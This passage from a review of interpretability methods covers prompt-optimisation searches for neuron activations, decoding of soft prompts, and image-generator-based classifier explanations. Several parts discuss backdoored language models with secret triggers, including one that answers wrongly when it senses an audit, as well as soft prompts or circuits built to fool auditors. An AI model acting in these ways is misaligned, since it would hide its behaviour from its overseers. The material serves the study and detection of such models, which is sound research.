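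The right value of $\lambda$ differs from one neuron to another, so EPO uses eight at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each. In every round it makes 32 altered copies of each prompt by swapping single tokens, then selects from all 256 copies the one that scores best under each $\lambda$. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO discards all but one prompt and continues from that one. A run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

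The result is a frontier, a series of prompts in which each produces a higher activation but is less fluent than the one before. The table shows part of the frontier for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. Ordinary 12-token passages have a typical perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above the average on the logarithmic scale.

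| Prompt | Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 57 | 4.61 |
| MORESTON but has not escaped entirely un | 106 | 5.11 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 642 | 6.00 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 14,559 | 6.78 |

The frontier is more informative than any one of these prompts. The beginning of the prompt changes completely, but "not", "escaped", "entirely" and "un" appear in all four, so these tokens probably cause the activation. The neuron may respond when the model is about to complete the word "unscathed", which one could test with other sentences that lead up to that word. The frontier also shows that an almost ordinary phrase gets two-thirds of the highest activation. A neuron in layer 2 would have needed a different $\lambda$, because its most fluent prompt had an activation of −0.05 and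 its highest activation, 6.71, came from a prompt with a perplexity above 150,000.

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in more detail. It responds to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which suggest that the effects of several phrases add up. Finding these in existing text would require searching a great deal of it. At a similar level of fluency, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training text.

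That advantage did not hold when Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that matched random directions in the model's activations. Counting only reasonably fluent prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than EPO. EPO's results also vary between runs. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, the neuron responds to many unrelated things, so someone who ran EPO only once could easily describe the wrong pattern.

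### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) introduces 715 tasks for comparing such methods and proposes two ways to help EPO when it gets stuck. EPO can get stuck when a better prompt requires changing several tokens together and no single swap is an improvement. EPO-Assist sends the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds its variations to the search. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation. Every 15 rounds, a second language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, rewrites most of the rest.

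The tasks include 205 sparse autoencoder latents from two language models. Graham and colleagues compared the methods only on outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Within that range, EPO's prompts activated the latent more strongly than the best examples from training text in 95.1% of comparisons. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%. Some of these prompts are not very fluent, since a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues set the upper limit for ordinary text at about 6, though the two limits aren't strictly comparable because cross-entropy depends on the model used to measure it.

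The search can add to a written description of a latent, as two examples show. The training examples for one latent suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations with famous people from the past. The published description of another was misleading, since that latent mostly responds to the number "1". The prompts GPT-4o wrote from that description failed to activate the latent strongly, while the EPO methods found inputs that did.

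In other tasks, a prompt can succeed for an unexpected reason. In one story, economists assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the task was to rewrite an earlier sentence so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" likely in its medical sense.

Graham and colleagues also used models that they or others had trained to behave abnormally when a secret trigger appears, so they knew the correct answer. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one. Swapping one token at a time gives no sign of progress towards a longer password, because the model's behaviour doesn't change until the whole password is present.

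The choice of target made a large difference in another of these models, which gives wrong answers when the prompt suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO never found the trigger by maximising the wrong answers. Graham and colleagues used labelled examples to find a direction in the model's activations that indicates an audit. When EPO maximised that direction instead, its prompts came much closer to the trigger and produced the wrong answers nearly every time. This method requires examples of the trigger, so it can't discover an unknown one, but the result suggests the search works better on a well-chosen internal feature than on the model's output.

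### ADAPT and the failures of earlier searches

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) looked more closely at why searches over text get stuck. They tested GCG on latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and found three problems.

- The derivative is a noisy guide. Among swaps that raised the activation, those with the best estimates were hardly more common than the rest, although they did include more of the large gains. The estimate also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.
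- The starting prompt matters. One written by a language model led to a higher activation than one made of random tokens in 62% of comparisons.
- Chance matters as well. Runs from the same starting prompt typically ended up to 20% apart, measured against the latent's highest activation on real text.

ADAPT addresses each of these problems. It begins with a beam search, which builds prompts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the 30 best prompts at each stage. ADAPT reads a latent's activation at the last token, so if it only appended tokens, each addition would change where the activation is measured. For a latent that responds to a single word, the search would end up repeating that word. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt.

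The main search then chooses replacement tokens in one of two ways, with equal probability. It either uses the derivative, as GCG does, or draws them from the language model's predictions, which can supply tokens that the derivative undervalues.

ADAPT keeps its prompts in three groups throughout the search. Each group has two guaranteed places, and the remaining places go to the prompts that have improved most on their own group's record. No group can take more than twice its share. This prevents near-copies of one early success from filling the search, and it gives the user several independent examples of what activates the latent.

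Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 latents from six layers, giving each run about 80 seconds. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, EPO on 78.6%, and beam search alone on 84.0%. GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps explain why combining the two works well across layers.

EPO does much worse here than in *ContextBench*, where it beat GCG on 92.4% of latents, but the two comparisons used different measures. Graham and colleagues discarded prompts outside a set fluency range, which removed most of GCG's, while Cardoso and colleagues measured raw activation. Cardoso and colleagues also gave GCG six independent attempts, whereas EPO searched variations of similar prompts.

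### Does a prompt have to be fluent?

Thompson and colleagues assume that fluent prompts are easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a fluency penalty to GCG. Heavier penalties lowered the activation, so the penalty did not help the search avoid dead ends. Three people, including one of the researchers, then rated prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the known examples). A moderate penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Ratings did correlate with activation (0.645 for plain GCG). Nearly all prompts that activated a latent more than any real text did were interpretable, even when they made no sense as sentences. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

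With pixels, by contrast, the images with the highest activations were often the hardest to interpret. One reason may be that even a jumbled prompt contains whole words, while a jumbled image may have no recognisable parts. Using sparse latents instead of neurons probably helps too.

The raters saw an explanation of each latent alongside real text that activates it, and a prompt could get a 5 only by matching them. A prompt that revealed something missing from the real text, as "exmaple" did for Thompson and colleagues, would therefore score lower. The ratings show that a search can recover a known pattern, but not that it can find a new one, or that readers could have identified the known one from the prompt alone.

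### Activating two latents together

A search can also look for text that activates two latents at once. As with pairs of neurons in an image classifier, the easier one can dominate if the search simply adds the two activations. Cardoso and colleagues instead maximise

$$\big(f_i(t)^{0.1}+f_j(t)^{0.1}\big)^{10}$$

which strongly favours balance. Activations of 10 and 0 give a value of 10, activations of 9 and 1 give about 3,260, and two activations of 5 give 5,120, although the sum is 10 each time.

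The clearest result combined a latent for the Marvel films with one for magnets. The optimised prompt contained "Stark magnet", where "Stark" refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark. The method worked when one latent responded to a broad topic and the other to particular words. Two latents that each respond to a specific word often can't both be active at the same position. Cardoso and colleagues present only a few examples, so it isn't clear how often the method succeeds.

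### Training a model to describe activations

All these searches take more than a minute per feature and produce a prompt that somebody still has to interpret. An alternative is to train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The trained models could recover information that fine-tuning had put into the other model, even when it did not appear in the text that produced the activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used the results of existing interpretability methods as training examples, and found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model could. A trained explainer is quick to use and answers in ordinary sentences,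 but it can give a fluent answer that is wrong, with nothing in the answer to reveal the error. An optimised prompt comes with a measured activation, and the explainer's description could be tested against one too, by writing text that fits the description and measuring whether the feature responds.

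## Can an optimised prompt be read as language?

A search over text embeddings produces a list of numbers, and the quickest way to put it into words is to find the nearest token in the vocabulary. Pennisi and colleagues partly described DiffExplainer's result for the "bee" output this way, reporting that its embedding moved closer to "flower". Training tends to place words with related meanings near each other, so a point beside "flower" may have much the same effect as the word itself. This isn't guaranteed, because the model receives only real words during training. Nothing in training controls how it responds to the points between them, and a search can end at any of those points.

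### A nearest word with no effect

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that an embedding is a single number $u$, and that the target network's response to it is

$$r(u)=\cos^2(5\pi u)$$

The vocabulary contains two words, at 0.5 and 1.0, and the search ends at 0.4.

| | Position | Distance from the search result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest word | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
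| Farther word | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Someone who reported the nearest word would name one that does not excite the network at all and miss one that excites it fully.

The reading fails because the response falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.1, exactly the distance to the nearest word. If the response varied ten times more slowly, as $\cos^2(0.5\pi(u-0.4))$, it would be 0.98 at the nearest word and 0.35 at the farther one, so the nearest word would be a good label. The dispute therefore depends on how quickly a real network's response changes compared with the gaps between words. A single case is easy to check by giving the network the nearest word and measuring the response.

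### Prompts that solve one task and read as another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, investigated this with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They kept its weights frozen and trained soft prompts that made it classify texts. They also collected 62 passages that had nothing to do with the classification tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. For each task and passage, they searched for a soft prompt that solved the task while its nearest tokens spelled out the passage:

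$$\min_{p}\;\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the classification loss with soft prompt $p$, $E(t)$ contains the embeddings of the irrelevant passage $t$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.01. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length from the same starting point without the second term.

The table shows the average results. The last column measures how closely the nearest tokens match the irrelevant passage, with 100 for a perfect match. A score of 94 or more usually means that one word is wrong.

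| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained (%) | Accuracy, tied to irrelevant text (%) | Match with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The constraint barely reduced accuracy. One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, whose nearest tokens were a line of computer code, classified film reviews about as well as the unconstrained prompts did.

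Khashabi and colleagues then wrote accurate descriptions of each task and used them as the passages. The average relative loss of accuracy was again about 1.5%. So prompts that read as descriptions of the right task worked no better than prompts that read as something irrelevant.

Their explanation has two parts. First, each token is the nearest one to every vector in a region of the embedding space, and that region contains infinitely many vectors. In the one-dimensional example, the word at 0.5 is the nearest to every $u$ below 0.75, and the response takes every value from 0 to 1 within that range. Second, a soft prompt enters the model before the first layer, so every layer can magnify a small difference between two vectors in the same region. This suggests that the loss should be smaller in larger models, and on the two-class film reviews it fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2%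 in the largest.

The experiment proves that misleading prompts exist, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary search finds them. Each search started at the irrelevant passage and included a penalty for moving away from it, which nobody trying to explain a classifier would impose. However, Khashabi and colleagues say that the tokens nearest to ordinary soft prompts also tend to seem irrelevant, and that different random starts lead to different prompts.

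Some of their results give more support to nearest-word readings. Prompts of only four tokens struggled to stay accurate while also matching the passage, and the match fell below 60. DiffExplainer can use a single learnable token, so the problem may be less severe there, although results from GPT-2 may not carry over to an image generator. Some of the mismatched words were also clearly related to the task. In a film-review prompt tied to a sentence ending in "passive sheep", the nearest tokens read "terrible sheep", and accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for an exact match. A news prompt gained the word "Category", but other prompts gained unhelpful words such as "Messi" and "GoPro", so a reader would already need to know the task to pick out the useful ones.

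A soft prompt's maker could also use its nearest words to deceive people. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and publishes its nearest words as proof that it is harmless. The prompt could discriminate against a minority even though its nearest words described a fair assessment.

### Gibberish that produces birds

The opposite case is a text that means nothing to people but has a fairly consistent effect on a model. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) found apparent examples in DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. DALL-E 2 was bad at drawing text, and a prompt for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, produced a picture with garbled captions. When Daras and Dimakis typed the garbled words back in as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced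 birds. Another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs or pests.

They proposed that DALL-E 2 had developed a hidden vocabulary. As evidence, they showed that the strings could sometimes be combined. When they put "eating" between the strings for birds and bugs, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. The bird string also worked in prompts for different styles, such as a cartoon. When they used a garbled subtitle from a picture of two whales talking about food as a prompt, DALL-E 2 produced pictures of seafood.

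These strings are less dependable than a vocabulary ought to be. The string for bugs produced bugs or pests in only about half of the pictures, and mostly other animals in the rest. In some styles, the bird string produced flying insects. Daras and Dimakis also say that the method doesn't always work and that finding a robust string takes a lot of experimentation. If someone tries many strings and keeps those that seem to work, some will look meaningful by chance. A fair test would fix the strings and their supposed meanings in advance, then have people who don't know those meanings label new pictures.

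Daras and Dimakis also suggest a less surprising explanation, that the strings may be adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder. In that case, the encoder happens to give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to the one for "bird". They could not check this because they had access only to DALL-E 2's pictures, not its internal vectors.

Under this explanation, nearness measured after the text encoder has processed the prompt would predict the effect. Khashabi and colleagues measured nearness before the first layer. Fewer layers remain after the encoder to magnify a small difference, so comparing encoded prompts should predict the effect better than comparing raw embeddings, though this would still need testing on the pictures.

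### Getting a description from the model itself

Nearest-word decoding also treats each vector separately, although the meaning may depend on several vectors together. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the language model's own ability to write instead. Their method, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. The model processes the soft prompt, and the researchers record the resulting vectors at one of its layers.
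2. They give the model a second text, which lists descriptions of a few other tasks and ends with placeholder tokens.
3. At a chosen layer, they replace the placeholders' vectors with the recorded ones and let the model continue the text.

If the model has processed the soft prompt as a task description, its continuation should describe that task. For a prompt trained to separate subjective from objective sentences, one continuation was "subjective opinion or objective fact?" The best descriptions named every class.

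Ramati and colleagues found that the descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, while the pool of example descriptions used in the second text stayed the same. The descriptions must therefore contain some information from the soft prompt, so the model was not merely imitating the examples.

Ramati and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, which matter more to an auditor than the name of the task. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI are correlated with particular answers, so a model can guess the answer from a word without understanding the sentences. The researchers changed the second text to request the features used for each answer, and the correlated words became more frequent in the descriptions as training proceeded.

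To see whether the shortcuts affected behaviour, Ramati and colleagues took the examples containing a given word and compared how often the model chose the associated answer with how often that answer was correct. For example, if the second sentence follows from the first in 65% of the examples with "outside", and the model predicts that it does in 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. The model was usually biased in the expected direction when a description contained one of these words, and otherwise the bias averaged about zero. This is a correlation, and they point out that a causal test would require editing the description, turning it back into a soft prompt, and seeing whether performance changed.

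### Training a translator

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) first trained thousands of soft prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, each on its own small dataset. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to take a soft prompt as input and write a description of its task.

One version handled only classification and wrote a list of class names. On new tasks it recovered 80% of the correct names on average, while InSPEcT recovered none. For a soft prompt that sorted sentences about five kinds of medicine, it found "antiviral", "antibiotic", "analgesic" and "antifungal" but missed "antipyretic" and added "antiseptic".

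InSPEcT's failure may have a lot to do with its settings. It requires choosing two layers, and most choices produce nonsense. Testing all 1,024 combinations on every classification task would have taken about 95 days, so Kongsomjit and colleagues chose one pair using a subset of the tasks. Having to choose is also a weakness of InSPEcT, because they did it by comparing the output with the correct description, which someone examining an unknown soft prompt wouldn't have.

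A second version of the translator covered more varied tasks, such as summarising and translating. Kongsomjit and colleagues used its descriptions as ordinary prompts to test whether they were more than plausible. On average, a description kept 32% of the soft prompt's performance. Some of the loss must come from wrong or incomplete descriptions, but even a perfect description might do worse than vectors tuned for the task. Comparing these results with the human-written description's performance would show how much any good description loses.

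The translator was trained to reproduce a description of each task, which Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge only approximates what the soft prompt encodes. If a soft prompt solves a task by exploiting a shortcut, such as the word "outside" in SNLI, the training rewards the translator for naming the official task and never for mentioning the shortcut. The equivalent in the bee case would be training an explainer to answer "bee" for every network with a bee output, including one that had learned to detect only flowers.

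Another approach is to make the prompt readable during the search. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, added interpretability objectives to PEZ and to another prompt-tuning method, RLPrompt. In experiments with GPT-2, more interpretable prompts did worse at the task. Optimising a proxy for interpretability also led to odd behaviour. Khashabi and colleagues had similarly warned that a search that rewards both performance and readability can find a prompt that is effective and readable but describes the wrong task.

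InSPEcT and the translator both need a model that can generate text. CLIP's text encoder only produces vectors, so neither method applies directly to a soft prompt for Stable Diffusion. The usual substitute is to caption the generated images, but the low activation scores of DiffExplainer's captions suggest that this also loses information.

### Words that a person can type but not interpret

DEXTER chooses only tokens from a vocabulary, so its prompts need no decoding and a reader sees exactly what the generator received. But a reader can see a word without knowing why it worked, as the records of DEXTER's searches show. Carnemolla and colleagues listed each word that replaced the previous best one, both for searches that started from a random word and for searches that they deliberately started from a misleading one.

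| Class | First word | Recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Patio | Random | head, book, man, the, republic, tree, window, house, courtyard, terrace, patio |
| Patio | Misleading | restaurant, school, house, pool, residence |
| Grocery store | Random | fan, coffin, factory, sale |
| Grocery store | Misleading | motel, library, wedding, party |

Carnemolla and colleagues read these paths as a gradual approach to the most meaningful word. The first path fits that description well from "house" onwards. DEXTER selects for the classifier's score, not for similarity in meaning, so the sequence from "house" to "patio" is evidence that, for this class, words closer in meaning scored better.

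The earlier words are harder to interpret. "The" doesn't refer to anything a generator could draw, and "republic" has no obvious connection with patios. Perhaps Stable Diffusion generates grand buildings and paved squares when the prompt includes "republic", or an image generated with the word may have scored well by chance.

For "grocery store", the paths never approach the class, and they end at two unrelated words, "sale" and "party". Both words could make the generator draw people among colourful displays, which would fit another of DEXTER's results. When Carnemolla and colleagues added "diversity of food items", "presence of people" and "colorful displays" to a prompt for a grocery store, its activation score rose from 84% to 95%. If that is why "sale" and "party" worked, the useful explanation lies in the generator's associations with the words. Their ordinary meanings might instead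 lead a reader to think that the classifier looks for price tags and balloons.

Even a familiar word in a familiar sentence can act in more than one way at once. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that DALL-E 2 sometimes drew both senses of an ambiguous noun in the same picture. A single word could also change the properties of two objects, or appear as one object while altering another. People normally give each word in a sentence one role, so if a search for a baseball class returned "bat", a reader would think of the wooden kind and might not suspect that the animal sense had also contributed.

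Longer prompts can also be gibberish even when every token is real, as many of PEZ's are. Fluency penalties reduce this problem but lower the activation somewhat. DEXTER's fixed sentence keeps its prompts grammatical, but a grammatical prompt can still fail as an explanation, as "a picture of a coffin" does for grocery stores.

Replacing a word in an optimised prompt with other words can test whether its effect comes from its ordinary meaning. If "sale" raises the "grocery store" output because of what it means, "discount" and "bargain" should raise it too. If they don't and "crowded shelves" does, then "crowded shelves" is the better explanation, even though the search never found it.

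## Does the explanation describe the network or the image generator?

Replacing "sale" with "crowded shelves" would test what a word contributes, but the classifier would still receive only the generator's images. DiffExplainer, DEXTER, UNBOX and LINE all use a generator to turn text into images, so their results depend on both networks. An apparent finding about the classifier may therefore be due to the generator.

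### Features that go missing and features that tag along

If a generator can't draw a feature, a search through that generator can't show that the feature excites the network. LINE's language model proposed the label "weighted axis" for the weightlifting neuron, but the label scored only 0.16. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for such abstract concepts, the lighting and camera angle in the prompt often affected the picture more than the concept did. The low score could therefore mean that the neuron doesn't respond to weighted axes or that it was never shown one. The researchers expect similar trouble with medical and satellite images, which general-purpose generators may draw badly.

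A score of zero is just as ambiguous. When Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 pictures of a howler monkey and 100 of a balance beam from the class names alone, Robust ResNet-50 recognised none of them. The classifier may depend on something the pictures lacked, or Stable Diffusion may have drawn the wrong thing. Asking people what the pictures show would help to distinguish these explanations.

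The opposite error occurs when the generator often draws something extra next to the feature that activates the network, and a reader mistakes the extra feature for the cause. Words can mislead in the same way. For example, "hive" might score well for a bee output only because the generator draws bees around hives.

### Flowers in nine pictures out of ten

This error is hard to notice, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a generator draws a clear bee whenever the prompt asks for one and adds flowers to 90% of the pictures, while the classifier accepts every picture with a bee, whether or not it has flowers. If someone captions 50 accepted pictures, about 45 captions will mention flowers, and a language model given those captions will probably conclude that the classifier relies on flowers.

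Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted pictures that contain flowers:

$$P(\text{flower}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{flower})}{P(\text{accepted})}\;P(\text{flower})$$

This classifier ignores flowers, so the fraction equals 1 and the result is 90%, which is simply the generator's own habit.

Now take a second classifier that responds only to flowers. It accepts 90% of the same pictures, and all 50 captions mention flowers. The two classifiers work in completely different ways, yet their captions differ by only five mentions in 50. Even captions of the rejected pictures might not settle the matter, because only one picture in ten lacks flowers and a few mistakes by a real classifier could hide the pattern. Changing the prompt separates the two much more clearly:

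| Picture | Accepted by the bee classifier | Accepted by the flower classifier |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt "a bee" | 100% | 90% |
| A flower without a bee | 0% | 100% |
| A bee on bare paper | 100% | 0% |

Someone has to check the pictures before counting them, since the generator may add objects the prompt didn't ask for, such as a bee on the flower or flowers on the paper. UNBOX's single-word checks resemble the second row, but nobody checks the pictures for added objects.

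### What a maximum leaves open

Even a generator without such habits would leave a problem that applies to all constructed images, including those made by optimising pixels. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions how reliable feature visualisations are in general. An invented neuron shows how badly they could mislead. Let its response be

$$f(x)=(1-g(x))\,a(x)+g(x)\,b(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 for a synthetic image and 0 for a photograph, $a$ responds to bees, and $b$ responds to flowers. Every image that a search constructs is synthetic, so the search reaches only $b$ and ends at a flower. On photographs, the neuron responds to bees and nothing else. Someone who wanted to pass an audit could build a circuit like this on purpose.

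An ordinary network has no obvious reason to contain such a neat switch. It could still respond differently to photographs and generated images, because training on photographs doesn't constrain how it handles other images.

We can learn little about the rest of a function from its maximum. If a neuron's response $f$ is highest for the image $x^*$, we know only that $f(x)\le f(x^*)$ for every other image $x$. Suppose two neurons both respond most strongly to the same generated flower, with an activation of 10. The first has an activation of 6 for a photograph of a bee and 1 for a photograph of a street, and the second has the reverse. Their visualisations are identical, but they rank the photographs in opposite orders. To predict the response to photographs, we need a further assumption, for example that the response falls gradually as an image becomes less like $x^*$.

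Searching over text doesn't remove either problem. The pictures look natural, but they are still synthetic, and a network could react to traces the generator leaves in them. The conclusion about the maximum also becomes weaker, because it covers only pictures the generator can produce from some prompt. Researchers can still test a word on photographs, but most published tests don't do this.

### Adding the reported cues to a prompt

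Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether DEXTER's written reports describe what the classifier uses. GPT-4o mini extracted up to five phrases from each report, each naming something that could appear in a picture. The researchers added these phrases to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]", generated 100 pictures, and compared the activation score with the score for the class name alone.

Across 30 classes, the average score rose by 16.33 points, from 64.73% to 81.06% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 7.43 to 25.24 points). The score rose for 20 classes, stayed level for seven and fell for three. Nine classes started at 100%, so 20 of the 21 classes that could improve did.

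The comparison lacks a control cue, a phrase that suits the class but does not come from the report. Without one, we can't tell whether the specific details in the reports helped or whether any sensible detail would have. ChatGPT's descriptions of the same classes, which did worse than the bare class name, are only a partial substitute. A closer control would take cues from captions of pictures generated with the class name alone. If those cues also raised the score by 16 points, the reports would have added nothing about the classifier.

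Some of the gains are also easier to credit to the classifier than others.

| Class name in the prompt | Added cues | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | women wearing miniskirts | 19 | 100 |
| Cowboy boot | various types of boots | 83 | 96 |
| Puck | ice hockey gameplay, player confrontations | 0 | 79 |
| Snorkel mask | young individuals, sharks | 41 | 94 |
| Space bar | grid layouts with framed artworks, black-and-white imagery | 6 | 57 |
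| Rifle | individuals in dark clothing, jackets and sunglasses, aiming | 85 | 68 |

The cues for "miniskirt" and "cowboy boot" repeat the object's name. Mentioning miniskirts twice may make Stable Diffusion draw them more reliably, and "ice hockey" may specify the kind of puck. The result for "space bar" is better evidence about the classifier. Its cue, framed artworks in a grid, doesn't describe a keyboard key, so the classifier may be responding to the grid, which looks something like a keyboard. One could check this by giving the classifier a photograph of a gallery wall.

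Carnemolla and colleagues describe the test as adding the single most salient cue, but many prompts add several cues, so we can't tell which one helped. The same generator also produced the pictures the reports are based on and the pictures for the test. "Young individuals" might raise the score for snorkels because Stable Diffusion draws young people in swimming pools, in which case the cue would work even if the classifier didn't respond to people.

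*UNBOX*, which used a different generator (FLUX.1-schnell) and a standard ResNet-50, also reports that water, waves and marine animals trigger the "snorkel" output even without a snorkel. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from one generator's biases, although the two generators may share biases if they were trained on similar images.

Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the scores depend on the starting noise. They generated three sets of 100 pictures for each of eight classes, and the standard deviation was never above 2.5 points. The scores are therefore repeatable, but this doesn't rule out errors caused by the generator, because a generator that adds flowers to 90% of its pictures of bees would produce equally stable scores.

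### Starting the search from the wrong word

DEXTER tried to show that its results reflect the classifier and not the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion by starting searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the "tiger" output. These searches produced prompts with an average activation score of 76.8%, compared with 75.4% after an ordinary start.

This shows that a bad first word doesn't usually prevent the search from finding a high-scoring prompt. It doesn't test the generator's influence, because both conditions used the same generator. If Stable Diffusion tends to put flowers next to bees, it will do so whatever the first word was. Testing that influence would require changing the generator, for instance by training it further on pictures of bees without flowers, and checking whether the explanation changes.

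### Biases that the researchers planted

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty by biasing a classifier themselves. For DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues trained one FairFace classifier on data with too many men in their twenties and too many women in their fifties, and another on balanced data for comparison. They then generated a report for each age group from each classifier.

| Training data | Age group | What the report concludes about sex | Other claims in the report |
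|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 20–29 | A slight focus on men could suggest a bias | Bias in skin tone, idealised facial features |
| Unbalanced | 50–59 | Women predominate | Lighter skin, youthful features, serious or neutral expressions |
| Balanced | 20–29 | No significant bias | None |
| Balanced | 50–59 | No inherent bias | Too many serious or neutral faces |

The comparison between the classifiers is the most useful part, because the same generator was used for both. Both reports on the unbalanced classifier mention the planted bias and neither report on the balanced one does, so the generator's tendencies alone can't explain the difference. But these are only four reports on two classifiers. Each search involves chance, and the wording about men is so cautious ("slight focus") that a second run might not repeat it.

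The claims about other biases are harder to assess. Nobody planted a bias in skin tone, and FairFace balances its ethnic groups. The classifier may have acquired one anyway, or Stable Diffusion may generate certain skin tones more often. The instruction to mention ethnicity in the captions could also contribute to these claims, because the model that writes the report then receives a list full of skin tones.

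In the report on people in their fifties, GPT-4o mini suggested that the classifier had learned social standards that equate youth with attractiveness. Captions can show that the faces look young, but not why. Stable Diffusion may draw young faces unless the prompt prevents it.

Pennisi and colleagues tested DiffExplainer on a classifier in which they had planted an ethnicity bias. Comparing the results with those from an unbiased classifier matters at least as much here, because the image generator may itself produce people of some ethnicities more often than others.

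Carnemolla and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate the four reports from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.01. But the raters were given the answer first. For the report on the unbalanced classifier's younger group, they read that the training data contained too many men, and then rated whether the text accurately identified the bias. The ratings therefore measure agreement with a known fact. A report that listed every common bias might also have done well, since one item on the list would be right. A harder test would be to hide the facts and ask people which classifier had the planted bias.

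GPT-4 also rated the reports, using the same information as the human raters, and gave an average of 4.48. Carnemolla and colleagues found its ratings statistically equivalent to the human ones, within a margin of half a point. Agreement was poor for the balanced classifier's younger group, where GPT-4 averaged 4.80 and people averaged 3.89.

As a further check, they used the same captioning and writing steps on training photographs and compared the resulting reports with DEXTER's. The average similarity was 0.90, where 1 means identical in meaning. A high score is unsurprising because the same models wrote both sets of reports, about the same age groups and with the same headings. The score would mean more if a report on the unbalanced classifier were clearly less similar to one based on the balanced photographs, but they don't give that comparison.

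They also applied DEXTER to four ImageNet classifiers. It labelled "jeep" as biased for a standard ResNet-50 but not for the robust version, a difference that can't come from the generator alone. It labelled "baseball player" as biased for all four, which they take as a sign of bias in ImageNet. They may be right, but a generator that always surrounds baseball players with the same scenery would also lead to the same result for every classifier.

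### Comparing the answer with the class name

UNBOX's main evaluation compares its five words with the same three references as the ablation, but covers all 30 classes and includes rival methods. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 first and a vision transformer second. WWW, another method, labels neurons using the network's weights and a set of photographs.

| Method | Class name | Training captions | Validation photographs |
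|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

*UNBOX* calls these numbers similarities but also describes one as an accuracy. The evaluation has 30 classes, and random words score 0.03, or about one in 30. The numbers are therefore probably the share of cases in which the words match the correct class better than any of the other 29.

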